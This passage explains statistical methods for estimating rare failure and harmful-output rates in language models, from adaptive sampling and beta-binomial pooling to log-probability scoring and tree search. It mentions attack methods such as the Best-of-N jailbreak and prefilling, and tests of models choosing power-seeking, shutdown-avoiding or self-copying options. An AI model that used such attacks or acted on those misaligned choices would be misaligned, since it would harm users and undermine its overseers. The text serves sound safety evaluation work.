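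An evaluator can learn which kinds of query cause failures and generate more of them, instead of choosing from a fixed list. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000, which takes many samples to measure directly.

They wrote nine problem templates with interchangeable names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each. Their method starts by drawing versions at random and noting which values appear in the failures. It then draws those values more often, repeating the process for ten rounds. To estimate the overall failure rate, it gives less weight to failures on versions it had made more likely to be drawn. It also keeps drawing some versions uniformly, so that no kind of failure becomes impossible to find.

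The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit. About 81% of its failures involved a field of 35 units, and one recurring error was multiplying 35 by 43 incorrectly. Most of the other savings were between 1-fold and 17-fold. Kim and colleagues calculated these savings from the best settings they tried, after checking the intervals against a known answer, so an evaluator without that answer may save less.

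The method depends on failures being systematic, meaning that a few inputs cause most of them. Where the saving was 156-fold, a failure was a wrong majority vote among 16 outputs. Voting removes occasional errors, so the remaining failures come from inputs that the model usually gets wrong. With votes of four outputs, the saving on the same template was only 1.06-fold. The savings are also calculated by counting each vote as one inference, although it takes 16 outputs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for single outputs, which p describes, and for failures spread over many inputs.

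The experiments also did not reach five nines, a failure rate of 0.001%. The lowest rate they estimated was 0.017%, which is 17 times higher. Nine combinations of model and template had no failures in about 100,000 tries, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. The method learns only from failures, so until it finds one it is no better than uniform sampling. For the combinations with no failures, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.00053%, which assumes a million independent votes. But the researchers resampled their votes from 16 to 40 stored outputs per problem, so the bound is probably too low.

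Harmful answers may be less concentrated than arithmetic errors. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, eventually answered most of the harmful requests, often with a very low p. The rewording experiment suggests that some wordings are far riskier than others. But ordinary requests don't have a short list of interchangeable parts, like the numbers in a mathematics template, so the method would first need another way to describe what the risky wordings have in common.

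## Estimating across many queries when most show no hits

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries, draws 100 outputs from each and finds no hits. The 95% upper bound depends on which quantity the evaluator wants to bound.

| Quantity | 95% bound | Case that reaches the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average over these 1,000 queries | 0.00003 | every query has p = 0.00003 |
| Worst of these 1,000 queries | 0.03 | one query has p = 0.03 and the rest have p = 0 |
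| Average over the population the queries came from | 0.003 | 0.3% of queries always produce a hit |

The first two bounds apply to a fixed set of queries, so the chance of seeing no hits is the product of 1,000 terms, each (1 − p)^100, where p is that query's probability of a hit. For a given average p̄, the product is largest when all the queries have the same p, so it is at most (1 − p̄)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p̄ is about 3/100,000. The product also can't exceed the term for the worst query, the one with the highest p, so that query has the ordinary zero-count bound of about 3/100.

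A bound on the population average, μ, has to allow for queries that the test missed. A randomly drawn query gives no hits in 100 samples with probability E[(1 − p)^100], which is at most 1 − μ because (1 − p)^100 is never larger than 1 − p. The probability that all 1,000 queries give no hits is therefore at most (1 − μ)^1,000, which falls to 5% when μ is about 0.003, the 95% upper bound. One sample from each query would have given the same bound. If the same 100,000 samples were spread over 100,000 random queries and none were hits, the bound would be about 0.00003.

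If we assume that no query in the population has p above 0.1, the population bound falls from 0.003 to 0.0003, because it then takes ten times as many bad queries to produce the same average.

Miller's warning against treating repeated outputs as independent applies here too. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, treating the attempts as independent made the standard error of the population average 2.9 times too small (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*).

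### When only some queries are clean

Usually a few queries produce hits and the rest are clean. Giving each clean query its own bound of 3/k is risky if someone will rely on all the bounds together. If 1,000 queries each have a p just above 3/k, about 50 of them will be clean by chance, and all 50 bounds will be wrong.

A simultaneous bound, b, has to hold for every clean query at once. A query with p above b is clean with probability at most (1 − b)^k, so the chance that this happens to any of m queries is at most m(1 − b)^k. Setting this to 5% gives

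b = 1 − (0.05/m)^(1/k) ≈ ln(m/0.05) / k.

For 1,000 queries with 100 samples each, the bound is 0.099 by the approximation and 0.094 by the exact formula, about three times the bound for a single query. The number of samples needed per query grows slowly with the number of queries. Reaching the same bound takes 3.3 times as many samples per query for a thousand queries as for one, and 5.6 times as many for a million.

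The largest hit probability among the clean queries is an example of a *maximum unseen probability*. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study it for problems such as finding genetic mutations, where each patient either has or lacks each of many mutations. In a language model test, a query corresponds to a mutation, and a round of one output per query to a patient. Colombi and colleagues start from the formula above and warn against replacing m with the number of queries that turned out clean.

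Suppose, for example, that all 1,000 queries have p = 0.067. Each has a 0.001 probability of showing no hits in 100 samples, so there is a 63% chance that at least one query looks clean. When that happens, the evaluator will typically see one or two clean queries and report a bound of 0.03 or 0.04, which is below the true p. The shortcut should fail in at most 5% of tests but fails in 63% here, because it doesn't account for the 998 or so other queries that could have looked clean.

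The bound can be lower when all 1,000 queries are clean, because a bad query is missed in that case only if it and every other query come out clean. An evaluator can plan to report 0.03 if all the queries are clean and 0.094 otherwise, and the overall error rate stays within 5%.

Colombi and colleagues also derive two bounds that use the hits. One replaces m with an effective number of queries that gives less weight to queries with many hits. It helps little when most queries are clean, since the effective number is then close to m. The other uses the sum of all the hit probabilities, which the evaluator can estimate as the total number of hits divided by k. If the 1,000 queries produce 50 hits in total, the estimated sum is 0.5, and the simultaneous bound falls from 0.094 to about 0.057. The bound can be lower because hit probabilities that add up to S can include at most S/b values above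 b. With a sum of 1, for instance, no more than 17 queries can have p above 0.057, so the number that could exceed that value and still show no hits by luck is far smaller than 1,000.

They suggest sampling until the bound falls below a chosen limit. The simple formula gives the required sample size in advance. For 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.01, it is about 990 samples per query. The two bounds that use the hits change as results come in, and their theorems cover only a single sample size, so checking them repeatedly raises the same problem as any other repeated look at the data. In simulations, though, the intervals were cautious and usually covered the true value in close to 100% of runs.

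### Pooling queries with a beta-binomial model

A bound allows each query with no hits to have the highest rate its own samples permit, but an estimate can also use the results from other queries. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once each way, nearly all the coins must be fair, because biased coins would have produced more matching pairs. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair too, even though its observed rate of heads is 100%.

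For hit probabilities, the usual approach is to assume that p varies between queries according to a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). The number of hits per query then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

P(h hits) = C(k, h) × B(a + h, b + k − h) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. The evaluator finds the a and b that make the counts from all the queries most probable. The estimate for a query with h hits is then

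(a + h) / (a + b + k).

Suppose the fitted distribution is Beta(0.1, 9.9), which has a mean of 0.01. With k = 100, about 78% of queries should show no hits, and each of those has an estimated rate of 0.1/110, or about 0.0009. The 95% upper limit for a query with no hits is about 0.005, less than a fifth of the zero-count bound. A query with five hits gets an estimate of 0.046 instead of 0.05. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, pools coding tasks in a similar way when there are few samples per task.

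Pooling only works if some queries have hits. If none do, the best-fitting value of a shrinks towards zero along with all the estimates, and the evaluator has to go back to the bounds. Pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes one query from the others. A request for nerve-agent instructions shouldn't get a low estimate just because 900 cooking questions produced no hits.

### The shape near zero

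The estimate of 0.0009 depends on how the model distributes clean queries over small values of p. Near zero, the density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a − 1), so a controls how strongly the queries concentrate there. Beta(1, 99) has the same mean of 0.01, but its estimate for a clean query is 0.005, more than five times as high. The data can rule out that particular alternative, because under it only 50% of queries would be expected to be clean.

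However, for values of p far below 1/k, the assumed shape of the distribution determines the answer, as the prior did for a single query. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), a query with no hits has a 42% chance of having a p below one in a million and a 21% chance of having one below one in a billion. Its median p is about 0.000005, less than a hundredth of its mean.

Some queries may also have a p of exactly zero, or so close to it that the difference never matters. The evaluator can add a separate group for them. Suppose half of all queries have p = 0 and the other half follow roughly Beta(0.26, 12.6). This model has the same average hit probability as Beta(0.1, 9.9) and the same share of clean queries at k = 100. Among 1,000 queries, it predicts 65 with exactly one hit, compared with 72 for the plain model, which is well within chance variation. Yet the two models give different forecasts for the clean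 queries:

| Further samples per clean query | Share that produce a hit, plain beta | Share that produce a hit, half of all queries at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36% | 25% |
| 1 million | 60% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 36% |

The two models give nearly the same average p for a clean query, 0.0009 and 0.0008, so an evaluator can use either to predict how many hits the clean queries will produce in the next hundred samples. But the estimate of how many clean queries can ever produce a hit depends mostly on which model the evaluator chooses.

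### What k samples per query can determine

Better curve fitting can't remove this problem. With k samples per query, the share of queries that show h hits is, on average,

C(k, h) × E[p^h (1 − p)^(k − h)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives powers of p no higher than p^k. The distribution of the counts therefore depends only on the first k moments of p, which are E[p], E[p²], ..., E[p^k]. If two populations of queries share those moments, they produce the same distribution of counts, and testing more queries can't distinguish them.

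Two populations of queries can give the same results at two samples per query and very different results at 1,000. In population A, 10% of queries have a hit probability p of 0.1 and the rest have p = 0. In population B, 2.7% have p = 0.19 and the rest have p = 0.005. Both have E[p] = 0.01 and E[p²] = 0.001, so with two samples per query, both give no hits on 98.1% of queries, one hit on 1.8% and two hits on 0.1%. But after 1,000 samples per query, 10% of the queries in A will have produced a hit, compared with 99% in B. Sampling a few dozen queries 1,000 times each would therefore reveal which population they came from, which sampling a billion queries twice each would not do.

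Tian and colleagues turn this into a limit on accuracy. They measure error by how far the estimated hit probabilities would have to move, on average, to match the true distribution. For any method, there is some population where the expected error exceeds 1/(4k), even with unlimited queries. At k = 100 that is 0.0025, which is larger than most probabilities in this field. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace the problem to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who tried in the 1960s to recover the spread of ability in a population from short tests. They fit the distribution without assuming a shape and show that this is close to the best possible method, though many distributions of p can produce the one best fit to the counts.

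Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, calculate how wide this uncertainty is on real data. They use public records of 10,000 attempts by Llama-3 models at each of more than 100 mathematics or programming problems, where a hit is a correct answer. For each set of problems, they calculate the exact distribution of hit counts that 16 or 64 attempts per problem would give if the number of problems were unlimited. They then find every value that the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could take, given that distribution.

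| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

The narrow ranges in the last column are encouraging, but they are for a forecast only 16 times beyond the data, and they ignore the ordinary uncertainty from having about 130 problems. A safety evaluator may want to extrapolate from 100 samples per query to a million. Forecasting is difficult when queries have hit probabilities roughly between one over the forecast number of samples and 1/k, because these queries usually show no hits in the test but produce them later. The number of such queries is a useful warning sign, although Singh and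 Singh show that it doesn't determine the width of the range by itself.

They also give a bound that needs only the number of clean queries and holds for any distribution of p. Let u and v be the lower and upper ends of the exact 95% interval for the share of queries that are clean after k samples. After t > k samples, the share is between u^(t/k) and v. The upper bound holds because further samples can only reduce the number of clean queries. The lower bound is the share that would remain if all queries had the same p, because clean queries disappear fastest in that case.

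If 783 of 1,000 queries are clean after 100 samples, the interval for the share of clean queries is about 75.6% to 80.8%, so the share still clean after 10,000 samples could be anywhere from nearly zero to 81%. The full counts would narrow this range, but an evaluator who reports a single forecast should at least know how much of its precision comes from the statistical model.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

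Several studies have found that the share of queries without a hit falls as a power law in the number of samples, which seems to offer a way past this limit. Each tenfold increase in samples multiplies the share by about the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is surprising, because for any single query with hit probability p, the chance of no hits in t samples is (1 − p)^t, which falls exponentially.

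The power law comes from averaging over queries. Suppose the density of p near zero is about c × p^(a − 1). After t samples, the average chance of no hits is

∫ (1 − p)^t × c p^(a − 1) dp ≈ c Γ(a) × t^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation that replaces p with z/t, so that (1 − p)^t becomes e^(−z) when t is large. Queries with p well above 1/t have almost all produced a hit by then, so those with smaller p control the curve. As t grows, the easy queries drop out and harder ones take their place at just the rate needed for a power law.

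For Beta(0.1, 9.9), the exponent is 0.1, so about 79% of the queries with no hits still have none after a tenfold increase in samples. The share of queries with no hits falls from 78% after 100 samples to 63% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law holds in the long run if and only if the density follows a power law near zero.

They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and, using data from the Best-of-N attack, on 159 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench. Individual queries followed exponential curves, and the averages mostly followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception on the harmful requests: the share of requests on which the attack had not yet succeeded fell faster than a power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the decline.

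The theory also suggests a way to forecast. An evaluator doesn't know the p of a clean query but knows what share of the queries are clean. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution whose total probability between 0 and 1/k matches that share, then read the exponent from the fitted curve. On simulated data, the errors in the exponent were about a tenth as large as those from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates and sample counts.

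The moment limit still applies. Two distributions can put the same total probability between 0 and 1/k but spread it differently, and the exponent depends on how it is spread. Singh and Singh construct two smooth densities that give identical counts at a fixed k but have exponents of 1 and 2. With an exponent of 2, each tenfold increase in samples eventually cuts the share of queries with no hits by a factor of 100, rather than 10. If some queries had p = 0, the power law would not hold, because the share with no hits would level off at the fraction of queries in that group.

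### How well the forecasts do

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested forecasts of this kind against real outcomes. They had 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They predicted the share of problems with at least one success after up to 1,000 attempts, using budgets averaging between one and 100 attempts per problem.

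Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales did worst and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The fitted points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and they differ in precision. The line may also follow a trend that holds only for small numbers of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues' method of sorting estimated success rates into bins did better, but it gave too many problems success rates near zero and so underestimated success at large numbers of attempts. A beta-binomial model fitted directly to the counts came closest to the true values across the models and datasets.

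Kazdan and colleagues combined that model with an adaptive sampling rule. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. The rule favors the hardest problems because forecasts for many attempts depend on them, while learning whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 adds almost nothing. The beta-binomial fit remains valid because the rule uses only past results.

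In a safety test where most queries are clean, this rule stops sampling a query as soon as it produces a hit and divides the rest of the budget equally among the clean ones. This is a sensible way to find out how many queries can produce hits, but it gives poor estimates of p for the queries that already have. On simulated data, adaptive sampling helped most when there was one very hard problem among many easy ones. On the real datasets, the researchers found it difficult to separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from the benefit of the better model.

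Singh and Singh found a case where the beta-binomial forecast failed badly. Llama-3-70B solved all but one of 127 GSM8K problems in more than 20% of attempts, and solved the remaining one 13 times in 10,000. That problem accounts for nearly all the expected failures after 1,000 attempts. A beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts per problem matched the easy problems but not the outlier. It forecast that 0.001% of problems would still be unsolved at that point, but the true share was probably about 0.2% and almost certainly at least 0.09%.

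CodeContests is closer to a safety test, since 87 of its 140 problems had no correct answer in 10,000 attempts. The forecast was that 72.3% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. This looks accurate if the 87 problems have p = 0, because the true share is then 71.3%. If each of them is instead counted as having half a success, the likely range is 67.0% to 69.1%, and the forecast is too high. Even 10,000 attempts per problem aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.

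Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own tests. With 10,000 attempts per problem, they couldn't measure any p below about 0.0001, and AI companies need forecasts for sample counts several orders of magnitude larger. The evidence therefore supports beta-binomial forecasts up to about 1,000 samples per query when no isolated group of queries behaves differently from the rest, but there is no comparable test for a million samples.

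### Predicting the wait for the first unsafe output

All the methods so far ignore what the queries are about. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) use the text of a query to predict how many outputs it will take to get the first unsafe one. They call this number, T, the time-to-unsafe-sampling. If outputs are independent, T averages 1/p.

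A query with no hits in 100 outputs is an incomplete observation, because the evaluator knows only that T is more than 100. Medical researchers face the same situation when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, and they call such observations *censored*. Survival analysis is the set of methods for using censored observations without assuming that the patient died when the trial ended or will never die.

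The aim is a lower bound L(x) for each new query x, such that T is at least L(x) for 90% of new queries. The method has five steps:

1. Sample a set of training queries and fit a model that predicts, from the text of a query, the number of outputs by which it will have produced an unsafe one with probability τ. Call this prediction q(x, τ).
2. Take a separate set of calibration queries. Before sampling, decide for each one whether to test it and set a maximum number of outputs, based on the model's prediction and a general cap, M.
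3. Sample each chosen query until it produces an unsafe output or reaches its maximum.
4. For each τ, estimate how often the first unsafe output comes before q(x, τ). If a query had a probability π of being chosen for testing, count it 1/π times, so that it also represents similar queries left out.
5. Choose the largest τ at which this estimated error rate, and the rate at every smaller τ, is at most 10%. For a new query, report q(x, τ) as the bound.

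The last step requires no outputs from the new query, so a developer could use the bound to decide which incoming queries need closer checks. The bounds are correct about 90% of the time even if the fitted model is inaccurate, because the calibration queries correct for its errors. However, a poor model makes the bounds less informative.

The guarantee has a margin for bad luck in the calibration data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for a share of new queries no smaller than

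0.9 − √( (2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / c ),

where c is the number of calibration queries and γ is the largest weight 1/π. With 20,000 calibration queries and δ = 5%, the guaranteed share is about 87% if γ = 1 but only 72% if γ = 10. Under the method's budget rule, γ is at most M divided by the average number of samples available per query (or 1, if that is larger). Extending the cap without extending the budget therefore weakens the guarantee.

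Under the budget rule, each query is either sampled for its full predicted wait, up to the cap, or not sampled at all, because stopping short of the predicted wait adds nothing to the error estimate and outputs beyond it don't improve the estimate. The method sets π, the probability of testing each query, to minimize the average weight within the budget. This makes π proportional to one over the square root of the number of outputs required, up to a maximum of 1. A query that needs 100 times as many outputs is tested a tenth as often and still uses ten times as much of the budget on average.

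Unlike Kazdan and colleagues' rule, this one can't move samples between queries as results arrive, because the weights would be wrong if a query's maximum number of samples depended on its outputs. However, its guarantee doesn't require outputs from the same query to be independent. It therefore covers cases such as a user regenerating an answer in a conversation where earlier answers affect later ones, provided the calibration data come from the same process.

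Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, which contains 99,442 sentence beginnings for a model to complete. They generated about 30 million completions with Llama 3.2 1B, including 500 for each training query, and used an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. The optimised method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget they tried, with little variation over five runs. The model's uncalibrated predictions were too cautious. A simpler scheme, which set the maximum for each query at random regardless of its text, gave invalid and unstable bounds when the budget was small.

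The experiment capped tests at 2,400 outputs per query. A query with a 90% chance of producing no hits in 2,400 outputs has p of about 0.00004, so the results don't reach the one-in-a-million range. Another weakness is that the method treats the classifier's labels as correct. The guarantee also assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the calibration queries, which may stop being true as users change their habits.

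The most important restriction for safety is that the 90% target applies to queries as a whole. Suppose 5% of queries always produce an unsafe output on the first try and the rest never do. A bound of a million outputs for every query would meet the target because it would be correct for 95% of them, but it would be wrong for every dangerous query. Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer can't pick out the queries with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. When fewer than 10% of queries produce a hit within the cap, the method can return the cap for every query. The method is therefore better for sorting queries by risk when unsafe outputs are fairly common than for certifying the safest-looking queries.

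## What log-probabilities can replace

All the methods so far estimate p by drawing outputs and counting hits. Some software also reports the probability that the model assigned to each token. With those probabilities, an evaluator can sometimes calculate in one step what would otherwise take millions of samples to estimate.

### The probability of one exact output

A model chooses each token given the query x and the tokens it has already written, so the probability of a whole output is a product. For an output o made of tokens t₁ to t_L,

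P(o) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × ... × P(t_L | x, t₁, ..., t_(L−1)).

Long products of this kind become extremely small, so software works with natural logarithms, which can be added:

log P(o) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + ... + log P(t_L | x, t₁, ..., t_(L−1)).

If a text has twelve tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, its total log-probability is −18, and its probability is e^(−18), or about 0.000000015. Direct sampling would need about 200 million outputs for a 95% chance of producing that text at least once, which would cost about $17,000 at the earlier price of $84 per million answers. Scoring the text takes a single pass through the model, because the model can calculate the probabilities at every position together when given the finished text.

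If the scored text includes the token that ends an answer, the result is the probability that the answer is exactly this text. Without that token, it is the probability that the answer begins with this text, which is usually more useful.

A behaviour rarely has only one wording. If a model could give the same dangerous information in 10,000 wordings, each as likely as the twelve-token one, p would be 0.00015. The probability of one harmful output is therefore only a lower bound on p, so it can show that a query is dangerous but not that it is safe.

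The evaluator can raise the bound by adding the probabilities of several harmful outputs. None of these outputs can be the beginning of another, because otherwise the sum would count some answers twice. But this helps little with long answers. At the same average log-probability of −1.5 per token, an exact answer of 200 tokens has a probability of about 5 × 10^−131, and no list of wordings anyone could write would bring the total near p. Length also distorts comparisons, since a longer target text nearly always has a lower probability.

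### Three measures of the same risk

Jones and colleagues used three measures to test whether Claude models would give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For chlorine gas, the first measure was the probability of one specific sentence that names the ingredients. The second was the probability of the keyword "bleach" given the query and the part of that sentence that precedes the keyword. For the third, they sampled outputs and counted how many contained the keyword anywhere.

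| Measure | Cost per query | Relation to p | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specific output | One pass | Lower bound, often far too low | Log-probabilities for a supplied text |
| Keyword after a fixed beginning | One pass | Can be far above or below p | Log-probabilities for a supplied text |
| Sampled outputs with a keyword check | 100 or 500 outputs | Right on average, apart from the check's errors | Text only |

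The keyword's probability can never be lower than the whole sentence's, because the sentence's probability is the keyword's multiplied by those of the other tokens. But the keyword's probability measures the risk from an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Suppose the fixed beginning has a probability of one in ten million, and the keyword follows it 80% of the time. The keyword's probability is then 0.8, although p for an ordinary user might be one in 100,000.

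The sampling measure is the closest to p, but it depends on a crude keyword check. Some of the 19 keywords are ordinary words, such as "red", "flow" and "carbon", which could appear in a harmless answer. The check would also miss a useful answer that avoided the keyword.

Jones and colleagues relied mainly on log-probabilities because they take less computation than repeated sampling. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, so scoring one sentence per query takes 1.9 million passes across all substances, while sampling 100 times per query would mean generating 190 million outputs. Log-probabilities also give every query a positive probability. With repeated sampling, so many queries had no hits that they couldn't fit one of their two forecasting methods.

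These shortcuts are reasonable for testing a forecasting method, which needs a quantity that varies between queries and takes little compute to check. But they don't justify reporting the probability of one sentence as the chance that a user gets dangerous instructions.

### When the answer is a single token

Log-probabilities can replace sampling when every possible hit is the same token in the same place. Jones and colleagues set this up with 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere, each with two options, one of them misaligned. They ended each prompt with the start of an answer, "My answer is option (", so the next token was the model's choice. The probability of the misaligned letter is therefore p itself, because no other wording counts as a hit.

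If that letter has a probability of 0.0003, one pass through the model gives the figure directly, while sampling would need about 330,000 answers to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%. Using single passes made it practical to test the questions under about 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a legal or medical assistant.

The evaluator should check how much probability falls outside the listed options. If the misaligned letter has probability 0.0002, the other letter 0.7 and all other tokens about 0.3, then p is 0.0002 counting all answers, but about 0.00029 counting only the two listed letters. Either figure is defensible if the evaluator states which one it is.

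The same approach works for yes-or-no answers, classification labels and tool choices, but it measures p only for the format tested. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour on open-ended requests.

### Sampling the beginning and reading the deciding token

Many behaviours fall between these cases. The beginning of the answer varies, but whether the answer is a hit depends on one later token. The evaluator can then sample the beginning and, instead of sampling the deciding token as well, read its probability. If g(b) is the probability of the deciding token after a beginning b, then

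p = E[g(b)],

and the estimate is the average of g(b) over k sampled beginnings. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use this identity for the probability that a given token appears a certain number of steps ahead. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible beginning. For GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, finding the exact probability of a particular third token would take about 2.5 billion passes.

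Partial sampling is more precise than direct sampling because it removes one of two sources of chance. The variance of a single direct sample splits into

p(1 − p) = Var(g) + E[g(1 − g)].

The first term comes from the choice of beginning, and the second from sampling the deciding token. Reading that token's probability instead of sampling it removes the second term. The benefit depends on how the risk is spread across beginnings. In every row of the table, p is 0.0001, and direct sampling needs about a million outputs for a 10% standard error.

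| Probability of the deciding token | Beginnings needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 after every beginning | 1 |
| 0.00005 after half, 0.00015 after the other half | 25 |
| 0.01 after 1 in 100, zero after the rest | 9,900 |
| 0.1 after 1 in 1,000, zero after the rest | 99,900 |
| 1 after 1 in 10,000, zero after the rest | 1 million |

In the last three rows, the number of samples needed depends on how common the risky beginnings are. When the beginning decides the outcome, partial sampling doesn't reduce that number. This could easily happen with harmful requests, if the first few words determine whether the model refuses or helps.

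Partial sampling can also hide a failure that direct sampling would make obvious. Suppose one beginning in 10,000 always leads to a hit, and the deciding token has a probability of one in a million after every other beginning. An evaluator who draws 1,000 beginnings will probably miss the risky one and report a p of one in a million with almost no standard error, when the true value is about 100 times higher. With direct sampling, the evaluator would probably have seen zero hits and at least had a reason to calculate an upper bound. Without an assumption about the beginnings that didn't appear, the guaranteed 95% upper bound from k clean-looking beginnings is still about 3/k.

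If a keyword could appear anywhere in the answer, the evaluator can sample whole answers and read the keyword's probability at every step. Writing h_t for that probability at step t,

p = E[h₁ + h₂ + ... + h_T],

where T is the step at which the keyword first appears, or the last step if it never does. If the keyword has a probability of one in a million at each of 100 steps, every answer gives an estimate of about 0.0001, even though hardly any of the answers contain the keyword.

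A word that spans several tokens needs more than one probability. If the tokenizer splits "goblin" into "gob" and "lin", then "lin" may be almost certain after "gob" and almost impossible elsewhere. Reading only the probability of "lin" would then save no samples, because the evaluator would still have to wait for the model to sample the rare token "gob". The evaluator should instead read the probability of "gob" at each step and multiply it by the probability that "lin" follows, which takes an extra forward pass.

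Boyd and colleagues go further and forbid the event while sampling. At each step, their method removes the tokens that the question rules out, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and weights the sample to correct for the change, as the next section explains. When estimating the probability that a GPT-2 sentence ends at a given step, the method had about a sixth of the variance of direct sampling for the same amount of computation.

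### Searching the tree of outputs

Sampling can miss a rare output no matter how the evaluator uses the samples. The evaluator can instead search for harmful outputs and add up their probabilities. Possible outputs form a tree in which each branch adds one token and has the probability the model assigns to that token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the probabilities along the way. The total probability of the harmful outputs found can't exceed p, the probability that the model produces a harmful output.

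Boyd and colleagues tested beam search, a standard method that keeps only the most probable partial outputs at each step. On GPT-2, they estimated the probability that a given token would first appear four steps ahead. With about 1,000 model calls, the median error was 82% of the true value for beam search and 13% for their weighted sampling. Beam search does badly when a model spreads its probability over many outputs, because any list of outputs then covers only a small share of the probability. On a dataset of mobile app use, raising the temperature moved beam search's error towards 100% and the sampling error towards zero.

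Combining search with weighted sampling gave lower errors than either method alone across four datasets with between 29 and 98 possible events per step. The combined method adds up the probabilities of the most likely outputs exactly and uses sampling to estimate the remainder.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies tree search to harmful answers. The method assumes that if the judge counts a partial answer as harmful, it also counts every continuation as harmful. When the search reaches a harmful partial answer, it can therefore add the whole branch's probability to the bound and stop exploring that branch.

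The main difficulty is deciding where to look. The method works as follows:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the query from an unrestricted model.
2. Run the tested model on both sets and average its internal activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer. The difference between the two averages gives a "harmful" direction.
3. Score each partial answer by how closely its activations match that direction, multiplied by the probability of the partial answer.
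4. Expand the partial answer with the highest score by adding each of its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens, and judge the results.
5. After using half the budget, extend the most promising partial answers with the single most probable token at each step, until they become harmful or reach the length limit.

A poor direction makes the search less productive, but the bound stays valid because it includes only outputs that the judge has marked as harmful. Unlike a confidence bound, it doesn't have a 5% chance of being wrong. (The printed pseudocode for the last step does not remove a harmful answer after counting it. An implementation has to do so, or it could count the same answer again.)

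Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with one query. In each setting, they gave direct sampling and tree search 1,000 tokens each, which is enough for only about 11 to 95 sampled answers. The table shows the results at temperature 1, with the model limited to its ten most probable tokens at each step.

| Model and request | Sampled hit rate | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from tree search |
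|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0 to 0.26 | 2 × 10^−14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4 × 10^−7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 0 | 0 to 0.092 | 8 × 10^−10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 0 | 0 to 0.10 | 2 × 10^−8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosive ingredients | 0 | 0 to 0.064 | 1 × 10^−17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 0.086 | 0.024 to 0.21 | 4 × 10^−9 |
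| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 0.047 | 0.006 to 0.16 | 5 × 10^−16 |

In the first five rows, sampling found no hits, but tree search proved that hits were possible. This is informative because the model could choose from only ten tokens at each step. With the full vocabulary, every text is possible, so we would expect a lower bound above zero.

The last two rows show that the bound can be far below the rate. In the Wi-Fi experiment, about 40 sampled answers were enough to put p above 0.006 with the usual confidence, while the tree search's bound was about ten trillion times lower. The bound also varied greatly with the search settings. For the Llama 3.1 8B request about explosives, allowing 20 tokens at each step instead of ten raised it from about 10^−17 to 2 × 10^−7. The tree search results therefore can't be used to rank queries or models by risk.

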